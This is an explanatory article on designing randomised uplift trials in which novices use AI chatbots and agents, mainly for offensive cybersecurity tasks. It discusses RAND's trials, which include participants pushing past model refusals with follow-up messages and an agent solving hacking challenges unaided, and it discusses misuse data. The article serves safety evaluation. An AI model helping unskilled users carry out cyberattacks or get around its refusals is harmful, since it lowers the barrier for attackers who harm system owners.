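# Human Uplift Trials in Which Novices Operate AI Agents

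## What an uplift trial measures and what changes when the AI can act

A human uplift trial measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can achieve on a task. Researchers give the system to some participants but not others and compare how the groups do. AI developers, government institutes and independent research organisations have run such trials in biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, medicine and education. Some of the results are relevant to whether a developer releases a new model, and with what restrictions.

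Most published trials with novices (people with no training in the task) have tested chatbots, which answer in a conversation and leave every action to the user. Developers now also sell agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to take many steps towards a goal. A novice can hand much of the work to an agent, so researchers have to determine how much of the result came from the person and how much from the software.

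### How a trial works

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies. They define such a study as one that measures how much access to an AI system, or use of it, affects human performance on a task relative to a control group. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, 15 were randomised controlled trials with at least two arms (groups whose members all work under the same conditions). The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

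Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about causes. If volunteers could choose whether to use the AI system, those who chose it would probably differ from those who did not. They might be more at ease with computers or more eager to finish, and those traits could produce a gap in the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in every trait, including ones nobody recorded. Any gap in the results then comes from access to the AI system or from chance, and statistical methods put limits on how much chance can explain.

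The control group works with the resources people ordinarily have, which for most tasks include the internet. People without an AI system can still search for instructions, read manuals and watch videos, so a comparison with people who had nothing would credit the AI system with help that a search engine already provides. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, used this arrangement. Laboratory employees who had never done wet-lab work attempted a routine exercise with bacteria. Some could consult an AI model, while the control group had internet access only. Keeping a control group away from AI has become harder since everyday software began to include it, and Paskov and colleagues list the control group's easy access to AI among the problems that distinguish these trials from older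 kinds.

Researchers also have to choose an outcome to measure, such as whether participants finished, how many steps they completed, or how long they took. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines for designing and judging such trials, a measure that is easy to score can miss the ability of interest, and AI tools can change the nature of the task itself. Scores may rise with AI while the human skill under study does not change. This may not matter much for a safety question, because a person who can do harm only with an AI system can still do harm. The relevant outcome is what the person achieves with the system, whether or not they learn anything.

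In a trial, uplift is the change in what a person achieves because of access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. The change can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents several incompatible uses of the word among leading AI organisations, including one at OpenAI, where it has described the improvement of one model over another. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a 7.5% "performance uplift" over an earlier model on a set of automated hacking challenges, with no human participants.

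### Novices as stand-ins for low-skill attackers

A state with a trained hacking team can already do much of what an AI system might help with. Regulators and developers worry at least as much that AI could increase the number of people able to cause serious damage. Amazon has written this concern into its rules. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* explains that the company evaluates its models' hacking abilities to avoid releasing one that could significantly lower the barrier to entry for malicious actors. Its evaluation combined automated tests with expert red teams, specialists who use a model as an attacker would to find out what it makes possible. A trial with unskilled volunteers can directly show what unskilled people could do with the model, which neither of these methods does.

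Researchers cannot recruit criminals for a controlled experiment, so they use novices, assuming that the two groups start with similar skill. But a volunteer works for some hours on a target the researchers have set up, while a real attacker may have weeks, accomplices and strong reasons to persist. Paskov and colleagues found that several interviewees doubted the realism of their tasks, especially in studies of misuse, and seven of the 16 studies aimed in some way to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. It is not obvious whether trials overstate or understate the danger from determined attackers, because short sessions and weak motivation lower novices' results, while a clean, undefended test system raises them.

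Records of real misuse give some check on the stand-in. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises an analysis by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled people used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this small gap to AI now being able to carry out highly technical work for people who lack the knowledge to do it. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second.

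These figures support the worry about unskilled attackers, but they cannot measure uplift. They cover only people whom Anthropic caught and whose cases contained enough detail to analyse, and there is no comparison group to show what the same people would have managed without AI. Risk scores could have risen because AI made attackers more capable or because more capable attackers took up AI, and random assignment is designed to distinguish between such explanations.

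### Advice and execution

A chatbot supplies knowledge that the user must apply. Suppose a person with no programming experience wants to combine ten years of sales records from files in different formats. With a chatbot, she describes the files, copies the suggested code into the right program, runs it and reports back any error message. In each round, she has to describe the problem correctly, follow the advice without slips and notice when it is wrong. Wrong advice is hard for a beginner to notice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues found that chatbots frequently gave novices incorrect advice in transcripts from a 2025 wet-lab trial.

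With an agent, the same person can type one sentence, give the software permission to read the files, and wait. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes her instruction to the model, carries out the action the model selects, and returns the result so the model can select the next action. This repeats until the agent stops or she interrupts it. If a piece of code fails, the error message goes straight back to the model, and she doesn't have to see it.

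Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, defines agentic AI as systems that can pursue goals with some degree of autonomy. He argues that they will expand the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by relieving the shortage of expert-level human capacity. He writes about state operations, but the same reasoning applies to novices, who have no expert capacity of their own and might get it from an agent.

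How much an agent helps a novice depends on how often it goes wrong. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* covers the cyber findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026. The report concluded that AI systems could help at many points in an attack but could not reliably carry out long sequences without humans. It described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors. A specialist watching the agent can notice and correct these failures, whereas a novice may not realise that anything has gone wrong. An agent that often needs correcting would therefore help specialists more than novices, but the two groups could perform at a similar level with one that rarely does.

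Ready-made code falls somewhere between an explanation and an agent that writes and runs the code itself. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code assistance and some with the internet only. The group with code assistance progressed 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. IT-Online reports that a banned account's risk level did not correlate with the type of product its owner had used, whether a chat window, a direct programming connection to the model, or Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work.

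Researchers therefore need to record what the system could do during the session and what it did without the participant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that existing reporting frameworks largely omit guidance on documenting the instructions users received, the degree of autonomy, and how people modified or accepted the AI system's output.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

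RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, has given the same set of hacking challenges to people using chatbots and, separately, to an AI agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the trial with people to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on 157 participants from different skill tiers, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI tools and half were in control groups without them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

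The participants worked on three attack chains, which are sequences of linked challenges that each represent an operation from beginning to end. The chains covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The main measure was whether a participant completed a whole chain.

Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to completion in any skill tier. Nearly all participants failed the harder chains with or without AI, which statisticians call a floor effect. When almost nobody succeeds in either group, a trial that counts only completions cannot distinguish an AI system that gives people no help from one that gets them most of the way through a chain.

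The easiest chain gave more information. Its completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, while the gap for technical participants was 5 points. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence of "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies in which AI brings weaker performers closer to stronger ones. Their caution is right, because an 18-point gap in a small group can easily arise by chance. In an invented trial with 40 novices in each arm, where 30% finish without AI and 48% finish with it, the 95% confidence interval for the gap (roughly the range of true effects that the data do not rule out) runs from -3 to 39 points. That range includes both no uplift and an uplift large enough to alarm regulators.

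Perhaps the more useful finding is that novices benefited most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that access to AI gave people some combination of basic skill and motivation to carry on, but did not add a similar boost to every later task. This fits what one would expect of a chatbot, which can explain unfamiliar vocabulary and suggest where to begin. As the work becomes more intricate, a novice finds it harder to describe the situation accurately and to apply the answer. The positive result in *Script Kiddie Uplift* is also compatible with this pattern, because counting steps registers a gain of one step that a count of completed chains would miss.

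Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were again statistically insignificant. They also compare only people who finished, and access to AI may change who finishes. If AI helped some slower novices finish who otherwise would not have, the finishers in the two groups would no longer be comparable, despite random assignment.

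The model refused requests from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The uplift estimates therefore describe the 2025 models with their safeguards in place, used by people with varying skill at getting around them. These estimates suit a developer who wants to know what customers can do with a product on sale, but they understate what the same models could contribute if someone removed the safeguards.

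### The re-test with Claude Code

After the trial in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable system. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and model fees for the whole set came to less than US$20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their prompts and supervised the agent minimally, mostly to work around processes that had hung.

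The human participants had struggled with the same challenges for up to eight hours using 2025 chatbots. Easier tasks therefore cannot explain the difference, which is so large that a test of statistical significance is hardly needed. On the harder chains, completions rose from almost none to all. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these tasks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, a commercially available tool. Public attention at the time was on Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model with restricted access.

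They have strong evidence of what the agent can do but indirect evidence of what novices can do with it, because several things changed between the trial and the re-test.

| | Trial with participants | Re-test with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 to January 2026 | Published June 2026 |
| AI system | Several 2025 models, as chatbots | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Who gave the instructions | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |
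| Who carried out the steps | The participants | The agent |
| Comparison group | Random assignment to no AI | None |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Outcome | Hardly any completions of the harder chains | Every challenge solved |

The model, the scaffold and the user all changed between the two studies, so their effects can't be separated. Better models might have raised completion rates even as chatbots, and the 2025 models might have solved some of the challenges as agents. Finding out whether the danger comes from newer models or from the ability to act would require a trial that varies one while holding the other fixed.

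No novices took part in the re-test, so it produced no estimate of uplift. It is closest to an agent-alone baseline, in which the agent works from a fixed instruction with no participant, though the researchers did step in when a process stalled. It is plausible that the prompts were simple enough for anyone to type and that a novice would have done just as well on these challenges. But the researchers knew what a finished challenge looked like and could tell a hung process from a slow one. A novice might interrupt an agent that was making progress, accept a false report of success, or add a mistaken suggestion. Only a trial with novices can show how often these mistakes happen and how much they affect the results.

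Observational data give some reason to doubt that novices and agents work together so smoothly. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day, 36-challenge capture-the-flag competition run by the training company Hack The Box. The company compared 120 teams that used agentic AI with 958 human-only teams and found sizeable productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. This is the reverse of the skill-levelling that RAND's trial hinted at. However, the company analysed its own event, and the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so weak teams that used agents may have differed from weak teams that did not. Taken with the re-test, the competition leaves the matter unsettled. The RAND and Hack The Box results could both be right if the agents in the competition needed more human help than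 Claude Code did on RAND's challenges.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. In it, a researcher with no hacking experience used an open-source agent framework on challenges modelled on Austrian competitions. But this researcher was the only novice and a member of the research team, and a colleague who already knew the framework had chosen it. The study had no control group and took its performance benchmark from a survey of 29 competitors. One person's experience can show where a beginner gets stuck, but it isn't enough to estimate an average.

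Installation is another gap. Sperisen and colleagues' conclusion applies to people who can install Claude Code, and they acknowledge that some non-technical users may still find installing and running it daunting, although chatbots can now help. In the trial with chatbots, novices gained most from AI at the very start, which suggests that many would otherwise have given up there. A re-test that begins with a working agent skips the stage where beginners may be most likely to fail.

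The researchers also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target system, which saved it time and money. They warn that attackers' agents could likewise build on earlier break-ins where the owners had only partly repaired the damage. At least one run therefore started ahead of the others, and its time and cost understate what an agent would need to complete the challenge from scratch. In a trial, one participant's progress could carry over to the next in the same way, so researchers would have to restore every system to its original state between sessions.

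Finally, no one watched the target systems for intruders or responded to them. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future evaluations will probably need active defenders because the existing challenges are close to saturation. AISI has since reported, in May 2026, that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. In a trial with novices, saturation creates a ceiling, the opposite of the floor in RAND's trial. If the agent solves everything unaided, almost every participant who has it will succeed, and the trial won't measure what the person added.

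### Questions that a trial with agents has to settle

Neither of RAND's two studies was a randomised trial in which novices directed an agent. Anyone who runs one will have to settle several questions that either did not come up in chatbot trials or came up in a milder form.

- Which groups to compare. A group of novices with an agent could be set against novices with the internet, novices with a chatbot, the agent running alone, or trained specialists, and each comparison answers a different question.
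- What counts as success when the agent can declare a task finished and the novice has no means of checking.
- How to count time. An hour of work by an agent may contain a few minutes of human attention, and the participant may spend the rest waiting.
- Where the task begins. Researchers can hand over an agent that already works, or make participants obtain and install one, and they must decide how much training to give beforehand.
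- Which model to use, with which tools, and whether its refusals stay in force.
- How to keep the agent inside the test environment when the person supervising it may not understand what it is doing.
- How many participants the trial needs, and for how long its result will hold after newer models appear.

The last of these also depends on which future the researchers have in mind. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release, once they had become much better at it. Testing a novice who first uses an agent on the morning of the trial provides evidence about how well people use agents today, but a safety decision usually concerns the years in which the model remains available, when the same person may have used agents every working day.

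## Choosing the arms and the comparisons they allow

The groups a trial needs depend on the decision its result will inform. A developer deciding whether to release an agent, a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard, and an analyst revising a threat model (an account of who might attack, with what skills and by what means) may all ask how much uplift the agent gives, but each decision requires a different comparison.

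### From the decision to the estimand

The estimand is the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for checking the claims of a finished trial, and it is just as useful for defining the estimand of a planned one: in a named population and task, assignment to a named AI condition caused a change of a certain size in a human outcome, compared with a stated alternative, over a stated period. If a team can't fill in everything except the size of the change before it recruits anyone, it hasn't finished deciding what to measure. The alternative is often the hardest part to fill in.

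If a developer withholds a new agent, would-be attackers keep the tools they already have, which in 2026 include chatbots and older agents. The estimand for the release decision is therefore the change in novices' success rate when they get the new agent instead of the best tool they could get anyway. A comparison with the internet alone would count help that older products already provide as part of the new agent's effect.

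Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change in what people can do, because the reference point shifts gradually. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report one expert's warning about this "boiling frog" problem in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a revised version of their interview study. If four releases each raised novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, each might look acceptable, although the rate would have risen by 40 points in total. A developer can guard against this by keeping an internet-only arm in every trial, alongside the comparison with current tools.

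A trial meant to inform a decision about a safeguard needs two arms of novices using the same agent, one with the safeguard and one without. Comparing the safeguarded arm with the internet arm then shows how much uplift remains. An analyst revising a threat model has less use for the difference between two tools than for the share of novices who can now do the task and how close they come to trained specialists, because those results determine whom she should count as a plausible attacker.

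### Five candidate arms

Five groups cover these decisions between them:

- novices with the internet and no AI;
- novices with the internet and a chatbot;
- novices with the internet and an agent;
- the agent alone, working from a fixed instruction;
- experts, meaning specialists trained in the task, who in this comparison work without AI.

Researchers can compare them in ten pairs, of which seven are worth planning for.

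| Comparison | What the difference measures | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with agent and novice with internet | The full effect of giving a novice an agent | Release decisions, and tracking risk across models |
| Novice with chatbot and novice with internet | The effect of advice | Comparison with older trials |
| Novice with agent and novice with chatbot | The effect of letting the AI system act | Restrictions on the agent's tools |
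| Novice with agent and agent alone | What the novice adds or spoils | Deciding whether automated tests could replace a trial |
| Novice with agent and expert | The gap that remains between assisted novices and specialists | Threat models |
| Agent alone and expert | Whether the software matches a specialist without a skilled user | Threat models |
| Novice with internet and expert | How much skill the task demands | Checking that the task suits a trial with novices |

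Researchers can randomly assign volunteers only to the three novice arms, because the other arms consist of experts or the agent alone. Differences between the novice arms therefore support causal claims about the tools. Comparisons with experts or the agent alone are still informative, but they compare different kinds of worker, and researchers have to match the time limits, tools and scoring as closely as they can.

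When money is short, the expert arm should be the first to be cut, because specialists cost a lot to recruit. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues tested law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. None of the comparisons between novice arms depends on experts, and a team can sometimes borrow an expert score from an earlier study of the same task. Without an expert arm, the trial loses a check on difficulty, since a task that every novice fails may also be too hard for specialists. Asking two or three experts to try the task beforehand would provide most of that check.

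A team should drop the chatbot arm next, unless the trial is meant to inform a decision about the agent's ability to act. Without that arm, the trial can't show how much of the uplift came from the agent's actions and how much from the model's knowledge, a question that RAND's cyber studies left open. Dropping the agent-alone runs saves little, because they need no participants. The agent and internet arms should normally be the last ones dropped. But if the people of concern already use chatbots every day, a team that can run only two groups of novices may learn more by comparing the agent with a chatbot, although it couldn't then compare its result with older trials.

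*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the five groups on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks: novices with only the internet, novices with access to several AI models, the models alone, and experts. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored the experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that an assisted novice would beat an expert who had a whole day.

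The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to novices not drawing out the models' strongest contributions. A trial with only the two novice groups would have produced the same estimate of uplift but would not have shown this gap.

### Uplift and synergy as ratios

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions for any study of harmful uplift. People work without AI but with their usual tools, such as search engines; the AI system works alone; and people work with the AI system. Writing H, AI and HAI for the scores in the three conditions, they define two ratios:

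U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The uplift ratio, U, is 1 if the AI system made no difference and 5 if people scored five times as high with it as without it. The synergy ratio, S, divides the combined score by the higher of the person's and the system's separate scores, so a value above 1 means that the combination did better than either alone. The AI-alone condition also makes it possible to identify participants who merely pass on the system's output.

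Because U has no unit, it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different ways, such as by accuracy or items per minute. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the ratios from published evaluations of harmful tasks. The ratios ranged from 0.94, a slightly worse result with AI, to 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on a planning task. Opus 4 had a ratio of 1.82 on a different task, so quoting a ratio for a model without naming the task is misleading.

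For pass-or-fail tasks, the control group's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. If 25% of novices succeed unaided, U can't exceed 4, because the success rate with AI can't exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give U of 5 or more as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. U could not reach that threshold on this task, even if every novice succeeded with the agent.

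The opposite problem arises when no unaided novice succeeds. H is then zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the system has made possible something that was impossible before and deserves the highest level of scrutiny. That reading makes sense if the true rate is zero, but a trial shows only that nobody in the sample succeeded. If the true rate were 14%, a group of 20 novices would produce no successes about one time in twenty. If 12 of 20 novices succeed with an agent and none of 20 succeed without it, the ratio in the sample is infinite, but the data are compatible with a true ratio near 4. One lucky success in the agent arm, with none in the control arm, would also make the ratio infinite.

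The ratio U is unstable even when the control arm's success rate is slightly above zero. If 24 of 40 novices succeed with the agent and one of 40 succeeds without it, U is 24. One more success in the control arm would halve U to 12, but would reduce the difference between the success rates only from 57.5 to 55 percentage points.

Researchers should make the difference in success rates their main result when unaided novices rarely succeed, as on the harder challenges in RAND's chatbot trial. A difference is easier to convert into a number of additional successes. If 1,000 novices attempted the task, a gain of 50 percentage points would mean 500 more successes, whereas a ratio of 6 could mean 500 more or 5 more, depending on the unaided success rate. The ratio is more useful when scores are well above zero and for comparing results measured in different units. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers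 to publish the raw score for each arm, which lets readers calculate either figure.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a trial using a safe hacking exercise, 10% of novices complete the exercise with the internet, 20% with a chatbot and 60% with an agent. Suppose also that the agent alone completes it in 55% of attempts, and that 70% of experts complete it.

Uplift over the internet is U = 60 / 10 = 6. The agent alone did better than unaided novices, so synergy is S = 60 / 55, or about 1.09. Novices with the agent scored 50 points higher than novices with the internet. The chatbot accounted for 10 of those points, and the agent added the other 40. Novices with the agent also scored 5 points higher than the agent alone. The agent narrowed the novices' gap to the experts from 60 points to 10.

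A developer considering release can't simply quote the ratio of 6, because the effect of release depends on what people can already use. If chatbots are on sale everywhere but agents are not, the right comparison is with the chatbot arm, and the ratio is 3. If a rival already sells an agent of similar quality, releasing this one could have almost no effect, and the trial can't measure that without another arm that uses the rival's product. For a developer deciding whether to switch off the agent's ability to run commands, the relevant figure is the 40-point difference, because that change would make the agent something like a chatbot again. The analyst can see that novices with an agent now perform almost as well as specialists, so she may have to widen her list of plausible attackers.

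The 5 points that novices add are the least certain of these results. If the agent arm had 40 novices, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 45% to 75%. Assuming the agent-alone rate is exactly 55%, S could be between 0.82 and 1.36, so the novices might be raising the success rate substantially or lowering it.

A small average effect can also be the net result of large effects in opposite directions. If the agent alone would complete 55 of 100 attempts, novices might spoil 10 of these, for example by interrupting the agent too early, and rescue 15 of the 45 that would otherwise have failed. The total would be 60, the same as if they had spoiled none and rescued five. In the first case, though, a little practice or a clearer interface might raise the success rate to 70% with no change in the model. Researchers can look for spoiled attempts in the session logs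 by checking what the participant did just before the agent went wrong.

Low synergy should not reassure anyone, since a novice who only types in the assignment and waits can still get the task done. S is mainly useful for planning later tests. If novices consistently perform about as well as the agent alone, cheap automated runs may be enough for the next model, and the developer can reserve trials with people for tasks where their results differ from the agent's.

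### Comparing a chatbot with an agent

Both arms must have the same underlying model, time, target and background information for the 40-point gap in the example to show the effect of letting the AI system act.

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), a PACIS conference paper, provides a precedent for comparing an assistant with an agent. It compared GitHub Copilot's Ask, an assistant built into the programmer's editor, with Copilot's Agent, which carries out the work. The 24 developers worked on tasks that involved getting to know an existing codebase. Average completion time was 61.7% lower with Agent than with Ask, and perceived workload, measured by a standard questionnaire, was 57.4% lower. Code correctness did not improve significantly.

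The tools differed greatly in the time people took, but a trial that counted only correct results might have found little difference between them. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain in correctness. The participants were developers, who can apply a chatbot's advice competently. Novices can't be relied on to do that, so an agent might improve their correctness more. Appelt and Glauben also saw users shift from active collaboration to passive supervision. If novices did the same, their results would move closer to those of the agent alone, and synergy would move closer to 1.

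An earlier comparison, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in correctness. It recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. Task correctness was about 35% higher with the agent, and the students spent about half as much of their own time. They were not new to programming, since most had at least three years of professional experience.

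In that study, the agent always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, whereas students could pick among several models in Copilot's chat panel. Chen and colleagues considered the models similarly capable, but the comparison still mixes a small difference in models with the difference in tools. They also picked problems that existing agents had not solved unaided, which leaves room for a person to contribute and so raises the chance of finding synergy. A trial on problems that the agent always solves can never produce an S above 1, so the choice of tasks can rule out synergy in advance.

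Having each person use both tools removes differences in ability between the groups, which is valuable with so few people. But it is riskier with novices, because someone who has just watched an agent complete a task has learned something about how to do it and will bring that knowledge to the chatbot session. The students worked on different problems of the same type in the two sessions, which reduces this carryover but doesn't remove it. If a team can recruit enough participants, assigning each novice to one tool is safer.

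Neither experiment had a group without AI, so neither measured uplift over ordinary resources. But when the comparison group has a chatbot instead of only the internet, disappointment should account for less of the difference between groups. Participants always know whether they have an AI system, and Paskov and colleagues list the resulting expectations as a threat to these trials. People who hoped for an agent and got only a browser may try less hard.

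### Being offered an agent and using one

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines such a trial as one that measures the effect of AI "access or use". The effects of access and use are separate estimands because some people with access to an agent will not use it. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, gives both figures for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The 80% of workers who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The average reduction across everyone with access, including those who never used it, was about 1.4 hours.

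Random assignment protects the estimated effect of access from self-selection, but it doesn't protect a comparison of users with the whole control group, because participants choose whether to use the agent. Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing the effect of access by the share of the agent arm that used the agent. In the worked example, if only 80% of the agent arm had used it, the 50-point effect of access would imply an effect of 62.5 points among users. This method works only if the offer had no effect on people who didn't take it up and nobody in the control arm used an agent.

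The effect of access is the right main result for a developer asking what the general public would do with a product. The effect of use matters more to a safety team worried about determined attackers, since a person set on causing harm would probably use the best tool available. Publishing both is sensible, with the effect of access first because it rests on fewer assumptions.

Participants can also use an agent to different degrees. A cautious novice may ask it for an explanation and then type every command by hand, in effect using it as a chatbot. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as use, perhaps at least one action that the agent carries out on the task itself, and record how much of the work each participant handed over. The set of available tools can also make a result ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, when Anthropic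 released it, and only 11% of participants used it. Their result is therefore about access to a changing set of models and provides little information about Opus 4.

### AI in the control arm

A participant without an agent may be able to open one on a phone. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating than in a drug trial, where control patients probably couldn't get the drug. Information can also leak if participants from different arms talk over lunch and someone passes on what the agent suggested.

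Either kind of leakage usually makes the AI system look less helpful than it is. If a quarter of the internet arm in the worked example secretly used an agent and succeeded 60% of the time, the arm's success rate would rise from 10% to 22.5%. Measured uplift would fall from 6 times to about 2.7 times. This error is dangerous in a safety decision because it makes a model look safer to release than it is.

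Researchers have several ways to limit contamination between arms. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, participants could use their assigned tools only on study laptops during study sessions. Zhang and colleagues had the control group use a search setting that leaves out Google's AI summaries, and they logged every request to a model on their platform. Paskov and colleagues also mention blocking websites, scheduling the arms at different times, and offering an amnesty after the trial so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data.

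A bonus for success gives participants a motive like a real attacker's, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat by using AI. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no performance bonus, and argued that this left little incentive to break the rules. They still couldn't rule out that some had used AI elsewhere. A trial with bonuses needs stricter technical controls than one without them.

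People may also refuse to work without AI. In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported that 30% to 50% of the software developers it surveyed had held back some tasks from its trials because they didn't want to do them without AI (quoted in *Cyborg evals*). The measured benefit would then probably be too low, because the remaining tasks were the ones on which developers would miss AI least. *Cyborg evals* adds that engineers who now depend on AI would be slower without it than engineers were before it existed. Novices have less of a working routine to disrupt, but a volunteer who normally puts every question to a chatbot doesn't represent a person in 2021 with a search engine well.

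The estimand also depends on what "the internet" means in the control arm. It could be the internet as it is now, with AI summaries at the top of search pages, or a version with every AI feature removed. The first is closer to what a would-be attacker would have if the developer didn't release the agent, while the second is a more stable reference point for comparing trials over several years. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want researchers to state which technology the AI system displaces, and doing so makes a team less likely to describe one control group as if it were the other.

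### Letting participants choose their own route

Researchers also have to decide whether to prescribe a method or to set a goal and let participants reach it in any way the test environment allows. People with an agent may well take a different route from people with a search engine, so this choice affects what the trial measures.

METR has worked through the same issue for productivity at work. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), it separates three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the tasks people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster it makes the tasks they choose once they have it. Uplift in value compares the worth of everything they produce before and after. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the formulas. Write t0 and t1 for the time each task takes without and with AI, x0 and x1 for how many of each task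 a person does before and after, and u for the value of a set of tasks. Adding up over all tasks:

uplift on old tasks = Σ t0·x0 / Σ t1·x0

uplift on new tasks = Σ t0·x1 / Σ t1·x1

uplift in value = u(x1) / u(x0)

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code and doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33% on old tasks. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they now write four documents and eight pieces of code. Without AI, that would have taken 12 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50% on new tasks. The uplift in value is between the two. If each piece of code had originally taken five hours and AI cut this to one, with the day still split evenly, the three measures would be much further apart, at 67% on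 old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value under METR's assumptions.

The order of the three holds if people divide their time to get the most value from it and if doubling all the work doubles its value. METR warns that the order may not hold in practice, for instance because people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Speed gains can look too large when people take on extra work that AI does quickly but that wasn't worth doing before.

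Cunningham and Whitfill call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that a person would never have done without AI but now does often because it takes so little time. One of them started using Claude Code to build personal apps only when a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. The work would once have taken months and now took minutes, but he had never thought it worth the effort, so they conclude that he gained only modestly.

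Nearly every task in an agent trial is of this kind for novices. Someone who can't program does no hacking before the agent arrives, so x0 is about zero, and a claim that the agent saved them six months of study is a claim about uplift on new tasks. That is not a reason to dismiss the result, because METR's argument concerns value to the person who does the work. If few novices attempted an attack before, the effort was not worth it to them, but the attack could still harm others. A safety team should therefore replace the user's value with the harm that a successful user could cause.

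The distinction does help with the choice of route. If the trial prescribes a sophisticated method that agents are good at, the agent arm will far outperform the internet arm. But some novices without an agent might have reached the same goal by a simpler route, such as guessing a weak password, so the trial would overstate what the agent adds to their ability to cause harm. Prescribing a method that agents handle badly would lead the trial to understate it. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts pointed out that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

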